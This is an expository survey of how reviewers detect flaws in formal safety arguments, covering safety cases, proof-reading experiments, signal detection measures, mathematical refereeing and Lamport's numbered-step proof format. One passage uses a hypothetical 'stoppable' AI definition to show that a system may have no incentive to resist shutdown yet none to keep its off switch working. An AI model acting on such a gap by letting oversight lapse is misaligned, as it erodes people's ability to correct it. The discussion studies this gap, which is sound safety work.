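# How notation and exposition affect error detection in formal safety arguments

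## Formal safety arguments, their flaws and how detection is measured

A formal safety argument is an argument that a system is safe, written precisely enough for a reader to check its claims or its inferences step by step. Engineers have long written such arguments for aircraft and nuclear plants, and AI developers and government institutes began writing them for AI systems around 2024. These arguments can be wrong, and the people who rely on them mostly depend on reviewers to find the errors. Researchers in mathematics education, software engineering and safety engineering have asked how much a reviewer's success depends on which steps the author spells out, whether the text uses words, symbols or diagrams, and what questions the reviewer has to answer while reading.

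### Proofs, specifications and safety cases

A mathematical proof is a chain of deductions from definitions and known results to a theorem. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, an author can write a = 2m and b = 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Then a + b = 2(m + n), which is even. A careless author might write b = 2m instead. The algebra would still be right, but the argument would cover only the case where a and b are equal. Mathematics educators call the checking of a proof *validation*, and Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, distinguish it from ordinary reading. Someone validating a proof asks questions, recalls other theorems and builds small proofs of steps that the author left out, so a validation is often much longer than the proof.

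A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives an example from aviation. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. The requirement that they stay off in the air is written ¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en, which means that if the aircraft is not on the ground, the reversers are not enabled. The reviewer's task is to judge, not prove, whether this formula expresses what the engineers want. On its own it doesn't fully do so, because a system whose reversers never work would satisfy it. It also leaves open how the software decides that the aircraft is on the ground.

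A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and other industries adopted it later. Graydon observes that most safety cases contain reasoning like this: the engineers looked for hazards adequately; they have dealt acceptably with every hazard they found; therefore all hazards are acceptably managed. The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, because an adequate search can still miss a hazard. Changing the first premise to "the engineers have identified all hazards" makes the argument deductive, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion, but it moves the uncertainty into that premise.

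Safety cases can contain documents of the other kinds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal methods, meaning mathematical proof applied to systems, as one of seven families of evidence for AI safety cases. No one has yet made such cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Feakins and colleagues criticise the AI safety cases that researchers have sketched so far. In one of them, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. It lacks the warrant, the reason why one step follows from earlier ones. A gap is a place where the author leaves the reader to supply the warrant. Every readable proof has gaps, so a gap is not always an error, but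 it can conceal one.

A formal alignment proposal is a definition, model or theorem offered as a reason to expect that an AI system will act as intended. Suppose a paper defines a system as *stoppable* if switching it off never lowers the score that the system maximises, and proves that a certain training rule yields stoppable systems. Reviewing this paper involves three tasks. The first is to check the proof. The second is to check the definition as a specification, where a reviewer may notice that a stoppable system has no incentive to resist being switched off, but also none to keep the off switch working. The third, which belongs to a safety case, is to assess the evidence on whether the real system, once trained, maximises a score of the kind in the model. A mathematician may be excellent at the first task and have no practice in the third.

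### Where a flaw can sit

It helps to sort flaws by their place in the argument. *A Primer on Argument Assessment* (Holloway and Wasson, 2021) divides any argument into a conclusion, premises, reasoning, and bindings that tie its terms to things in the world. The assessor examines each part, any of which can be flawed, and then asks whether accepting the conclusion is justified.

The reasoning can contain a false inference, a step that does not follow. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found one in a safety case for flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe. The safety case used four premises to support its claim of having enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one was relevant to validity. The other three were that the authorities had specified various parts of the training,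 which is not evidence that the training is good.

An assumption can be false or missing. A safety case for a Swiss radioactive waste store relied on the assumption that future people who dig into it will have roughly present-day technology. Greenwell and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to avoid, but it may turn out to be wrong over the ten million years that the case covers. A reader can at least see it and challenge it. In a third case, on European air traffic control, the argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was. It did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The argument needed the assumption that the regions do not interact dangerously, which nobody had written down.

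A definition can fail to mean what its name suggests. In the crudest version, the author defines a key term so that the claim becomes trivially true, for instance by defining a "safe" system as one that passes the developer's tests. Subtler versions occur in computer-checked mathematics. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) examined a formal theorem about the hardness of a computational problem. The theorem's statement relied on forty definitions of its own, including one for the standard class of problems called NP. They point out that the theorem is about hardness only if its definition of hardness matches the usual one, and that someone has to compare the two. They do not say that the definitions are wrong.

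Finally, the conclusion can be weaker than the claim made for it. Kallel and El Louadi take an example from Flyspeck, the project that produced a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture on how densely equal spheres can fill space. The formal theorem bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c is a constant. In the intended statement one constant serves for every packing. In the formal one each packing may have its own:

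- intended: there is a c such that, for every packing, the bound holds;
- proved: for every packing there is a c such that the bound holds.

The second version still determines the density of any single packing as r grows without limit, but it gives no figure that holds for all packings at a given radius. The two versions differ in the order of two phrases. Checking the proof cannot reveal this difference, because the proof correctly proves the weaker statement.

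These categories overlap. One reader of the careless proof about even numbers will say that it assumes a = b, another will say that it generalizes from a special case, and both are right. The category each reader chooses depends on how they would repair the proof.

### Formal and informal fallacies

Philosophers also divide fallacies into formal and informal, which matters for what a computer can find. A formal fallacy is an error visible in the form of an argument alone, so it remains even if every name is replaced with a meaningless symbol. For example, "If the sensor fails, the alarm sounds; the alarm sounded; so the sensor failed" has the form "if P then Q; Q; so P", which is invalid whatever P and Q stand for. An informal fallacy is visible only from what the words mean. The classic example is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses.

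A completely formal proof can contain an informal fallacy. Graydon shows this with a few lines of Prolog, a programming language for logic. The premises are that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are adjacent to rivers. A rule adds that a thing is adjacent to whatever its kind is adjacent to. Prolog correctly derives that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. Any human reader sees that "bank" means a financial institution in the first premise and the side of a river in the second, but both premises use the same symbol, so Prolog can't distinguish the two meanings. The flaw is in a definition. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a fully formal proof follows by the rules. Of the four places a flaw can occur, it gives much protection only in the inference, and even there an author can enter a bad inference as a premise.

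Reviewers can also easily see informal fallacies in arguments that have none. Arguing from ignorance, for example, means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. But Graydon points out that a householder who looks around the garage, sees no car and concludes that there isn't one is reasoning well. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, one of the two reviewers flagged an argument of this sort in the waste-store case, but both later agreed that there was nothing wrong with it.

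### Counting hits and false alarms

To measure how many flaws reviewers miss, experimenters need to know how many there are, so they usually put errors into sound arguments on purpose. They mix the arguments that contain these seeded flaws with sound ones and ask reviewers to judge each. The hit rate is the share of flawed arguments that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound arguments that the reviewer flags. Neither rate is much use alone, since a reviewer who flags every argument has a perfect hit rate.

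Experimenters invent the seeded flaws, which may be easier to find than those that authors make by accident. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) reports that in a 2012 eye-tracking experiment by Inglis and Alcock, every mathematician rejected the arguments with clear mistakes, while undergraduates rejected about half of them. Flaws that easy could not show whether a new format helps mathematicians, who already catch them all. Reviewers may also object to something other than the seeded flaw. Selden and Selden found that students objected to errors in a part of one argument that had no bearing on whether it proved the theorem. A careful experiment therefore asks reviewers where the flaw is, as well as whether there is one.

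A detection test can use real flaws instead of seeded ones if someone has already identified them. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports a small test of how well an AI model judges proofs from papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Human reviewers had pointed out a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described 13 others as correct. The model rated 12 of the flawed proofs and 2 of the others at least 5 out of 10 for severity, a hit rate of 71% and a false alarm rate of 15%. Both rates depend on the human reviewers having judged the proofs correctly.

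Published figures that look like false alarm rates often measure something else. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts examined 29 errors that an AI check had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26, so about 10% of the flags were wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of sound proofs that were flagged, which could be far below 10% if the AI checked hundreds of sound proofs.

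When the hit rate and the false alarm rate rise together, it is not obvious whether reviewers have got better. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studies of perception, separates two things that could have changed. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the model. Applied to reviewing, it supposes that every argument arouses some degree of suspicion, that flawed arguments arouse more on average, and that the reviewer flags whatever passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed and for sound arguments, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

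d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell flawed from sound. A positive c means a reluctance to flag, and a negative c a readiness to.

Now suppose that reviewers read 50 flawed and 50 sound arguments in format A, and another group reads the same arguments in format B.

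| | Flawed, flagged | Sound, flagged | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| Format B | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 |

For format A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.1. For format B the values are 0.84 and −0.25, so d′ is also about 1.1. Format B made reviewers more likely to call any argument flawed, but no better at telling flawed arguments from sound ones. Both groups judged 70 of the 100 arguments correctly. Someone who looked only at hit rates would miss this and report that format B helps reviewers find a third more flaws.

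Format B might still be the better choice, because extra false alarms are worth accepting if a missed flaw can kill people and a false alarm wastes an hour. But the number of extra false alarms for each extra flaw caught depends on how common flaws are. If only 5 arguments in 100 were flawed, reviewers using format A would flag 3 of them along with 19 sound ones, and reviewers using format B would flag 4 along with 38. Format B would therefore add 19 false alarms to catch one more flaw.

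Distinguishing response bias from the ability to discriminate also matters for choosing a remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias. In that case, measures meant to restore the inspectors' ability to tell faulty items from good ones would fail. Similarly, the way a judge defines reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. A new review format could easily change how willing reviewers are to report errors without helping them tell flawed arguments from sound ones.

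The measure d′ is independent of bias only if suspicion is normally distributed, with equal spread, for both flawed and sound arguments. Checking this requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. Graded ratings can also be used to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen flawed argument gets a worse rating than a randomly chosen sound one, a measure that needs no fixed threshold. Guessing gives 0.5, and the AI judge in *SnapJudge* scored 0.81. With 50 arguments of each kind, the standard error of d′ in the example is about 0.27, so a study could easily miss a real difference of 0.5 between two formats.

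### Agreement, understanding and liking

Outside experiments, nobody knows exactly which flaws an argument contains, so researchers often measure agreement between reviewers instead. This is a weak substitute, because two reviewers who approve everything agree perfectly and find nothing. Graydon points out that assessors who report similar values may all be wrong, but if their values differ widely, at least some of them must be. Disagreement is common. In the aircraft-separation case, the two reviewers from Greenwell and colleagues flagged 15 and 18 fallacies, and the combined list had 29 distinct entries, so only four were on both. Part of the difference arose because one reviewer stopped noting a bad inference that kept recurring. Still, each reviewer found two cases of misleading language, and they were not the same two. Nobody knows how many flaws both reviewers missed.

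Comprehension is easier to measure than detection, but a reader can accurately describe what every step of a proof claims without ever asking whether the step follows. Graydon therefore proposes separate experiments on formal notation for safety arguments. One would test reading speed and comprehension among the managers and engineers who use such arguments, and the other would count the formal fallacies that reviewers miss. Detection depends partly on comprehension, since a reader has to know what a bank is to spot the flaw in the Desert Bank argument, but a format could well improve comprehension without improving detection.

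Readers' own opinions are even less help. Selden and Selden gave eight undergraduates four arguments for one theorem, only one of them a proof. The students tended to attend to surface features, and the researchers suspected that the students were worse at telling proofs from non-proofs than they or their teachers realised. A reader who likes a format may also trust what is in it. Holloway and Wasson define an argument as an attempt to convince, and reserve the word *cogent* for one that rationally justifies belief. Clear writing can make a bad argument more convincing too. If it does, it strengthens the reader's tendency to judge whatever a text presents as correct, which in the worked example means that c goes up while d′ stays the same. Psychologists call the general tendency to accept what one hears or reads truth bias, and "affirmation bias" is a convenient label for it in reviewers.

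## What mathematicians check in a written proof, and the steps authors leave out

Authors deliberately leave steps out of proofs, because a proof that stated every inference would be too long for anyone to take in. Readers have to supply the missing steps. Experiments on how they do this have mostly used short, undergraduate-level proofs. Most of the evidence on the long proofs in research journals comes from editors and referees describing their own work.

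### Checking a single line

A reader who reaches a new line in a proof first has to work out what it claims, if anything, and whether it needs support. A line such as "let k be a whole number" needs none, because it only introduces a name. If the line does need support, the reader guesses the warrant, or justifying reason, that the author had in mind, then checks whether it is true and applies here, usually by looking back at what earlier lines established. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) describes this process as determining that a step needs a warrant, inferring the warrant and evaluating it.

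Here is a short proof, slightly condensed from one they used. The theorem is that if n is a positive whole number and n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3.

1. Let n² = 3x, where x is a whole number.
2. Then n · n = 3x.
3. So n is a multiple of 3.

Line 1 restates the assumption and line 2 only spells out what a square is. All the work lies between lines 2 and 3, where the author gives no warrant. A reader might supply any of these:

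- 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product divides at least one of the factors. Both factors here are n.
- If n were not a multiple of 3, it would have the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. The squares of these are 9k² + 6k + 1 and 9k² + 12k + 4, and both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, so n² would not be a multiple of 3 either.
- Any number that divides a product divides at least one of the factors.

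The last of these is false, since 4 divides 6 × 6 = 36 but does not divide 6. An author who believed it would have written the same three lines, and could also have replaced 3 with 4 throughout and "proved" something untrue. A reader who knows the fact about primes fills the gap almost without noticing and approves the proof, but the approved argument is partly the reader's own. A reader who works through 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 has proved the whole theorem without using anything the author wrote.

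Inglis and Alcock cite a 2008 study in which Keith Weber, a mathematics educator, watched mathematicians get past some steps by trying examples or sketching an informal argument. The two authors point out that this can work only when the reader already believes the step. To reject a proof because its warrant is bad, a reader needs to know which warrant the author intended. Repairing a step in the proof of a textbook theorem does little harm, because the theorem is known to be true. A reviewer of a new argument doesn't know whether its conclusion is true, and an author who relied on a false warrant where a reader could repair it may have relied on it again where nobody can.

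### What eye movements show

Inglis and Alcock showed six short arguments to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. Cameras hidden under the screen recorded where each person looked. The participants read alone, took as long as they liked, and then judged each argument valid or invalid.

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
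|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiples of 3, with muddled algebra | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Multiples of 3, by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Multiples of 3, the short proof above | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Multiples of 3, assuming the conclusion | 0 | 11 |
| 5. The integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |
| 6. Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | 0 | 8 |

Every mathematician caught the clear mistakes in arguments 1, 4 and 6. The undergraduates rejected these three arguments no more often (26 of 54 readings) than the other three (28 of 54), which many mathematicians accept.

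Argument 6 contains a flaw that is easy to miss. It starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many primes of the form 4k + 1. Multiplying them all together and adding 4 gives a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The next line is the claim that every number with this property is divisible by a prime that also has it. This is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. The rest of the argument follows correctly from this line, so a reader who checks only how each line is used later will find nothing wrong. To find the error, the reader has to ask why the line itself should be true.

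The undergraduates and the mathematicians took about the same time overall, but the undergraduates spent 55% of it on formulas and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups looked at the formulas for about the same number of seconds. The percentages differed because the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often, 78.8 times per proof compared with 53.3, and the extra movements were mainly between neighbouring lines.

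Inglis and Alcock suspected that these movements were a search for warrants. For argument 6, they counted how often a reader looked from one line to the previous line and back. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that did not; for the undergraduates, the difference was 5.0. Since the undergraduates also looked back more where a warrant was missing, they may have noticed the gaps but put less effort into filling them.

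This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on one argument, which the researchers chose partly because the groups had judged it so differently. Six of its steps needed a warrant and only two did not. If the counts are totals, as they seem to be, a reader whose eyes moved more throughout the argument would therefore also show a larger difference between the two kinds of step. Eye tracking also doesn't show why people looked where they did.

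### Training readers to explain each step

If students see the gaps but don't work on them, a little instruction might help. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis tested this in three experiments in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014). In training that took 15 to 20 minutes, they told students to identify the key idea in each line and to explain the line in terms of earlier lines or things they already knew. They then showed students an example and gave them a proof to practise on.

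In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates either took the training or read about the history of right-angled triangles, then studied a proof and commented on it line by line. The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 on a test about the proof, and the others 14.2, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations. The trained students also supplied more missing warrants, giving an average of 6.0 explanations that drew on a definition or theorem not written in the proof, compared with 3.2 for the others. They made fewer remarks like "OK, this makes sense".

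In the second experiment, which used eye tracking on 28 students, training increased the number of eye movements between lines, even after allowing for reading time. In the third, which took place in ordinary lectures with 107 students, the benefit was smaller, at 0.41 standard deviations straight after training and 0.35 on a different proof 20 days later.

All these tests measured comprehension. Students answered questions about what terms meant, why a line followed, or whether the method would work elsewhere, but none of the tests required them to find a flaw. Hodds and colleagues suggest that students miss logical errors because they don't read thoroughly, which would mean that the training should help with errors too, but they did not test this. The training could conceivably make students worse at finding errors, because someone trained to find an explanation for every line may become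 better at inventing warrants for lines that have none.

In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked experts and novices to read one proof to understand it and another to judge its validity. The instructions made a negligible difference to how people's eyes moved. This gives some reason to hope that training which improves one kind of reading also improves the other. It also suggests that telling a reviewer to check an argument may not change how they read it, although eye movements would not show whether the reviewer had become more suspicious.

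Asking people to read for longer is probably not enough either. Alcock, Kilbey and Inglis, in *How do Undergraduates Read Mathematical Texts?*, recorded 38 students reading part of a graph theory textbook. Reading times ran from 13 to 35 minutes and test scores from 1 to 19 out of 20, with almost no correlation between them (−0.08). The average length of the students' eye pauses, which researchers take as a sign of mental effort, did not predict scores either. Hodds and colleagues had found longer pauses after training and interpreted them as deeper engagement, so that part of their evidence deserves less weight than their test scores.

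Instead of training readers, authors can state more warrants, so that readers only have to evaluate them. Inglis and Alcock favour this up to a point, but warn that a reader who never has to infer anything may stop thinking, and that detail which helps a beginner can get in an expert's way. There is a little evidence for the first worry. Hodds and colleagues describe an earlier study of "e-Proofs", on-screen proofs with highlighting and recorded commentary explaining the steps, in which students who used them retained less than students who spent the same time with the plain text. Leslie Lamport's format of numbered, nested steps is meant to serve both beginners and experts by letting them choose how much detail to open.

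### When is a gap a flaw?

The mathematicians in the 2012 experiment agreed about false statements but disagreed about nearly everything else. Five of the 12 rejected argument 2, which Selden and Selden had labelled "The Real Thing". One objection, partly about style, was that the ingredients were there but in the wrong order and poorly explained.

The objections to argument 5 were more mathematical. For any k other than −1, the integral of xᵏ is xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) plus a constant. The author chooses the constant so that this becomes (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), lets k approach −1, and gets ln x, citing "properties of e". One mathematician wanted to know how the author was defining the logarithm, since it is usually defined as the integral of 1/x, which is the integral the argument is trying to find. Another thought the argument was probably valid but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood".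 The author also assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is true here but needs a reason.

Mathematicians may disagree about a proof because some see problems that others missed, which a short conversation would settle, or because they hold different standards for how much an author may leave out. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed one argument from undergraduate calculus to 109 research mathematicians. The mathematicians again disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did, which looks more like a difference in standards than scattered oversights. Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it, as one would expect if people usually reject an argument because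 they have a definite objection and accept it because they haven't found one.

The 7–5 splits at Loughborough may overstate how often mathematicians disagree about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. In Weber's 2008 study, eight mathematicians judged the first four arguments in the table above. All eight agreed on two of them, one dissented on another, and two dissented on the remaining one.

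Even modest disagreement among experts complicates a detection experiment, though, because calculating a hit rate requires an agreed list of flaws. Experts will agree that a seeded false statement is a flaw, but some will say that a missing warrant is not.

### How mathematicians say they read

Mathematicians' accounts of their own checking may not be accurate. Several whom Weber interviewed in 2008 said they first skim a proof for its structure and then go back for the details. Inglis and Alcock saw no sign of this initial skim in the mathematicians they studied, who on average had spent half their reading time before they first looked at the last line.

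Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos replied that averages hide variation and that the proofs were too short to need skimming. They calculated that half of the mathematicians had read the whole of argument 5 within the first 30% of their time. Inglis and Alcock answered in *Skimming* (2013) that a single early glance at the last line means little, because a blink or head movement can produce one. One mathematician's eyes reached the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return to it until 51%. Inglis and Alcock judged from the plots that the fastest anyone had read the whole text was in about 30% of their time.

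The complaint about length was fair, and Inglis and Alcock (2018) partly addressed it in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*. Ten mathematicians each read a research paper from their own field, between 4 and 53 pages long. A reading counted as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time. No reading met this definition, although 92% of mathematicians in an earlier survey had agreed that they often skim.

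The 92% figure could still be right. The participants had to page through the paper in order with the cursor keys, which makes jumping around tedious, and they were asked to write a summary, not to check the proofs. Inglis and Alcock themselves raise the possibility that what mathematicians call a skim is an hour's reading, and that the line-by-line check comes later or not at all.

### What referees check

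Before a mathematics journal publishes a paper, an editor normally asks another mathematician, the referee, to check it. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024, *Social Studies of Science*) gives the fullest account of this process. It draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and 8 people who work for publishers, and on 100 technical reports by referees. The interviews have the same weakness as other accounts mathematicians give of their reading, but the reports record what referees wrote.

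The interviewees said refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average, and sometimes 50 or more. Most journals use a single referee, because the work is too burdensome to duplicate. Few referees claim to check a proof line by line. Referees look for the overall plan, then for the part that must overcome the problem's difficulty, and read that part closely. One interviewee would turn straight to page 37 of a 70-page paper on a famous question, knowing from previous attempts that the hard part had to be there. Referees also slow down where a result seems too strong for the methods or the writing suddenly becomes vague, and they pass over what seems plausible. One read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and "simply believed the second part".

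This is a sensible way to spend ten hours, but it misses a particular kind of error. One interviewee remarked that older referees who can see how to prove a lemma (a minor result used on the way to the main one) don't read the author's proof. They have supplied their own warrant, like the reader of the three-line proof. Referees also generally know who wrote the paper, and they check less when the author has a good record in the area. According to *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?*, the late Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who had found serious mistakes in his own work, concluded that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct.

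Editors disagree about how thoroughly referees should check proofs. According to Greiffenhagen, when Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove surveyed 13 editors in 2010, only about half expected referees to check every detail of a proof. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, a referee need only be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate.

Referees report steps they cannot follow far more often than errors that invalidate a result, which are rare. When they report such a step, they may not know whether the fault is the author's or their own. One referee reported a gap in a proof without knowing how serious it was. Another, looking at a revised paper, could no longer see why they had objected the first time. Authors usually fill a gap with a few more lines, but sometimes this forces changes elsewhere that open new gaps, and some authors withdraw the paper. Occasionally neither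 side can convince the other. One interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks looking for a mistake in a paper they believed was wrong, and did not find one.

While refereeing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Nick Katz frequently emailed Wiles about steps he could not follow. Wiles answered these questions easily until he reached one that had no answer, which exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had not noticed the flaw earlier, when he attended Wiles's lecture course on the same material. He seems to have found it as a referee because he made Wiles write down each missing justification.

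In practice, readers reject a paper over a gap when they don't expect the author to be able to fill it. Expert graders have applied the same standard to AI-written proofs. Scientific American reported in 2026 that they counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch, as journals do when they accept a paper "with minor revisions". Some of the answers were borderline.

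### Errors in print, and a missing experiment

Nobody knows what share of published proofs contain serious errors. In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but a list of known errors can't give an error rate, because it leaves out undiscovered errors and sound proofs. Greiffenhagen traces the claim that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed to a 1972 article by Philip Davis, who was repeating what a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had once told him, "somewhat in jest". Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that serious errors were rare, but they also told stories about errors in leading journals. In one, an author found a fatal mistake in his own paper while correcting the final page proofs, after the referee had approved the paper.

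Mathematicians mostly discover errors when they try to use a result, and according to one interviewee, the author is usually the one who finds them. Errors are therefore found in heavily used papers but remain in papers that nobody reads. Projects that rewrite published proofs for a proof checker have exposed other errors. Mathematics can tolerate imperfect refereeing partly because important results are tested again when people use them. A safety argument written for one system may never be tested this way, since other people have little reason to build on its intermediate steps, so an accident could be the first sign of an error.

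*Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of academic peer review, describes an experiment that measured how many errors medical reviewers miss. Researchers took three papers that a journal had already accepted, added nine major and five minor errors to each, and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and on average they found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%. This result doesn't transfer directly to mathematics, because medical reviewers look for faults in the design and reporting of studies, and one who has found two fatal faults may see no point in listing a third.

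No one appears to have run a comparable experiment with the referees of mathematics journals. The experiments on reading used arguments of about ten lines, so their results don't show how many mistakes referees miss in a 50-page paper. A proper test would need long research proofs, some with seeded flaws and some sound. If 400 referees each spent nine hours on one paper, the test would take 3,600 hours, and one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that perhaps five people in the world can follow all the details of some papers. Seeding the right kind of flaw would also be hard, because the natural mistake in a research proof is a gap where the author thought the missing step was obvious, and experts may disagree about whether such a gap is a mistake.

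## Numbered steps, nested proofs and divided specifications

When an author leaves a warrant out of a prose proof, nothing on the page marks the omission. *How to Write a Proof* (Lamport, 1993) proposed a format that makes such gaps visible by giving every step a number and a slot for its justification. In a later note on the paper, Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who needed long proofs that algorithms were correct, recalls that he first wrote them the usual way, as a series of lemmas in mixed prose and formulas, and soon lost track of what he had and hadn't proved. He then structured his proofs the way programmers manage that kind of complexity, by nesting small parts inside larger ones.

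### An error in prose and in numbered steps

Suppose that a plant has several controllers, some of which can reset others. The engineers have established two facts. If x can reset y, then y can reset x. And if x can reset y and y can reset z, then x can reset z. An author claims that every controller can therefore reset itself:

> Let a be any controller, and let b be a controller that a can reset. By the first fact, b can also reset a. So a can reset b and b can reset a, and by the second fact a can reset itself.

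Each sentence seems to follow from the one before. In Lamport's format the argument looks like this:

Assume that (A1) if x can reset y, then y can reset x, and (A2) if x can reset y and y can reset z, then x can reset z.

Prove: every controller can reset itself.

1. It suffices to assume that a is a controller and prove that a can reset a.
   *Proof:* By the meaning of "every".
2. Pick a controller b that a can reset.
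   *Proof:* ?
3. b can reset a.
   *Proof:* By 2 and A1.
4. Q.E.D.
   *Proof:* By 2, 3 and A2, a can reset a. By 1, this proves the theorem.

The error becomes visible at step 2. In this format, an author who picks something has to prove that it exists, and neither A1 nor A2 guarantees that a can reset anything. A controller that cannot reset any controller or be reset by one satisfies both assumptions and is a counterexample. The author could repair the proof by assuming that every controller can reset at least one controller, but the engineers would then have to check this on the real plant. In the prose version, "let b be a controller that a can reset" seems only to introduce a name, and readers rightly skip lines that do only that.

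In this format, the author also lists the assumptions and the goal at the top. Each proof cites the facts it uses by number, so a reader who doubts assumption A1 can search for every step that depends on it. The last step is always Q.E.D. ("that which was to be shown"), and its proof has to explain why the earlier steps establish the goal.

A reviewer who reported every blank after "Proof" as an error would raise many false alarms, because the argument may still be correct. Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, rewrites a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The theorem is that a function f whose derivative is positive throughout an interval is increasing there. Spivak begins, "Let a and b be two points in the interval with a < b." Written as a numbered step, this can't be proved, because an interval may consist of a single point. The theorem still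 holds for such an interval, because "increasing" means that f(a) < f(b) for every pair of points with a < b, and a single point contains no such pair. Spivak only needed to write that it suffices to assume a and b are two such points.

### How deep to go, and which facts a step may use

The proof of a step can be a short paragraph or another list of numbered steps. Step 2 of the Spivak proof uses the Mean Value Theorem, by which some x between a and b has a derivative equal to the average slope, (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). That theorem applies only if f is continuous from a to b, which neither Spivak's proof nor the first numbered version mentions. Lamport recommends imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after each assertion. Answering the child here produces three substeps:

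- 2.1. f has a derivative everywhere from a to b. *Proof:* These points all lie inside the interval, where f has a derivative by assumption.
- 2.2. f is also continuous from a to b. *Proof:* Every differentiable function is continuous, so this follows from 2.1.
- 2.3. Q.E.D. *Proof:* Steps 2.1 and 2.2 supply what the Mean Value Theorem requires.

A reader could keep asking for the justification of each step indefinitely. When a proof is meant to convince someone else, Lamport chooses the level of detail according to the reader's education. He has a stricter rule for authors checking their own work, which he repeats in *Making Math More Rigorous* (Lamport, 2022). They should expand the proof until everything seems obvious, then go one level deeper, because an author who already believes the theorem is a poor judge of what is obvious.

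In TLA+, Lamport's formal language for describing computer systems, an author can leave this decision to a proof checker by marking a claim OBVIOUS. The checker then tries to prove the claim without further help. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) describes a method in which a language model produces the nested structure by repeatedly breaking claims into smaller ones.

Nesting also restricts an assumption made for one step to the proof of that step. The proof of step 3.3.4 may therefore cite steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, but not step 2.4.1, which the author may have proved under an assumption made only for step 2. Suppose step 2 covers normal operation and assumes that the mains power is on, and step 2.4.1 is that the alarm works. If step 3 covers a power cut, its proof can't rely on step 2.4.1. In prose, "assume the power is on" might be two pages back,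 and readers have to guess how long the assumption applies. With numbered steps, a reviewer who knows nothing about alarms can see from the numbers that the proof of step 3 wrongly cites step 2.4.1.

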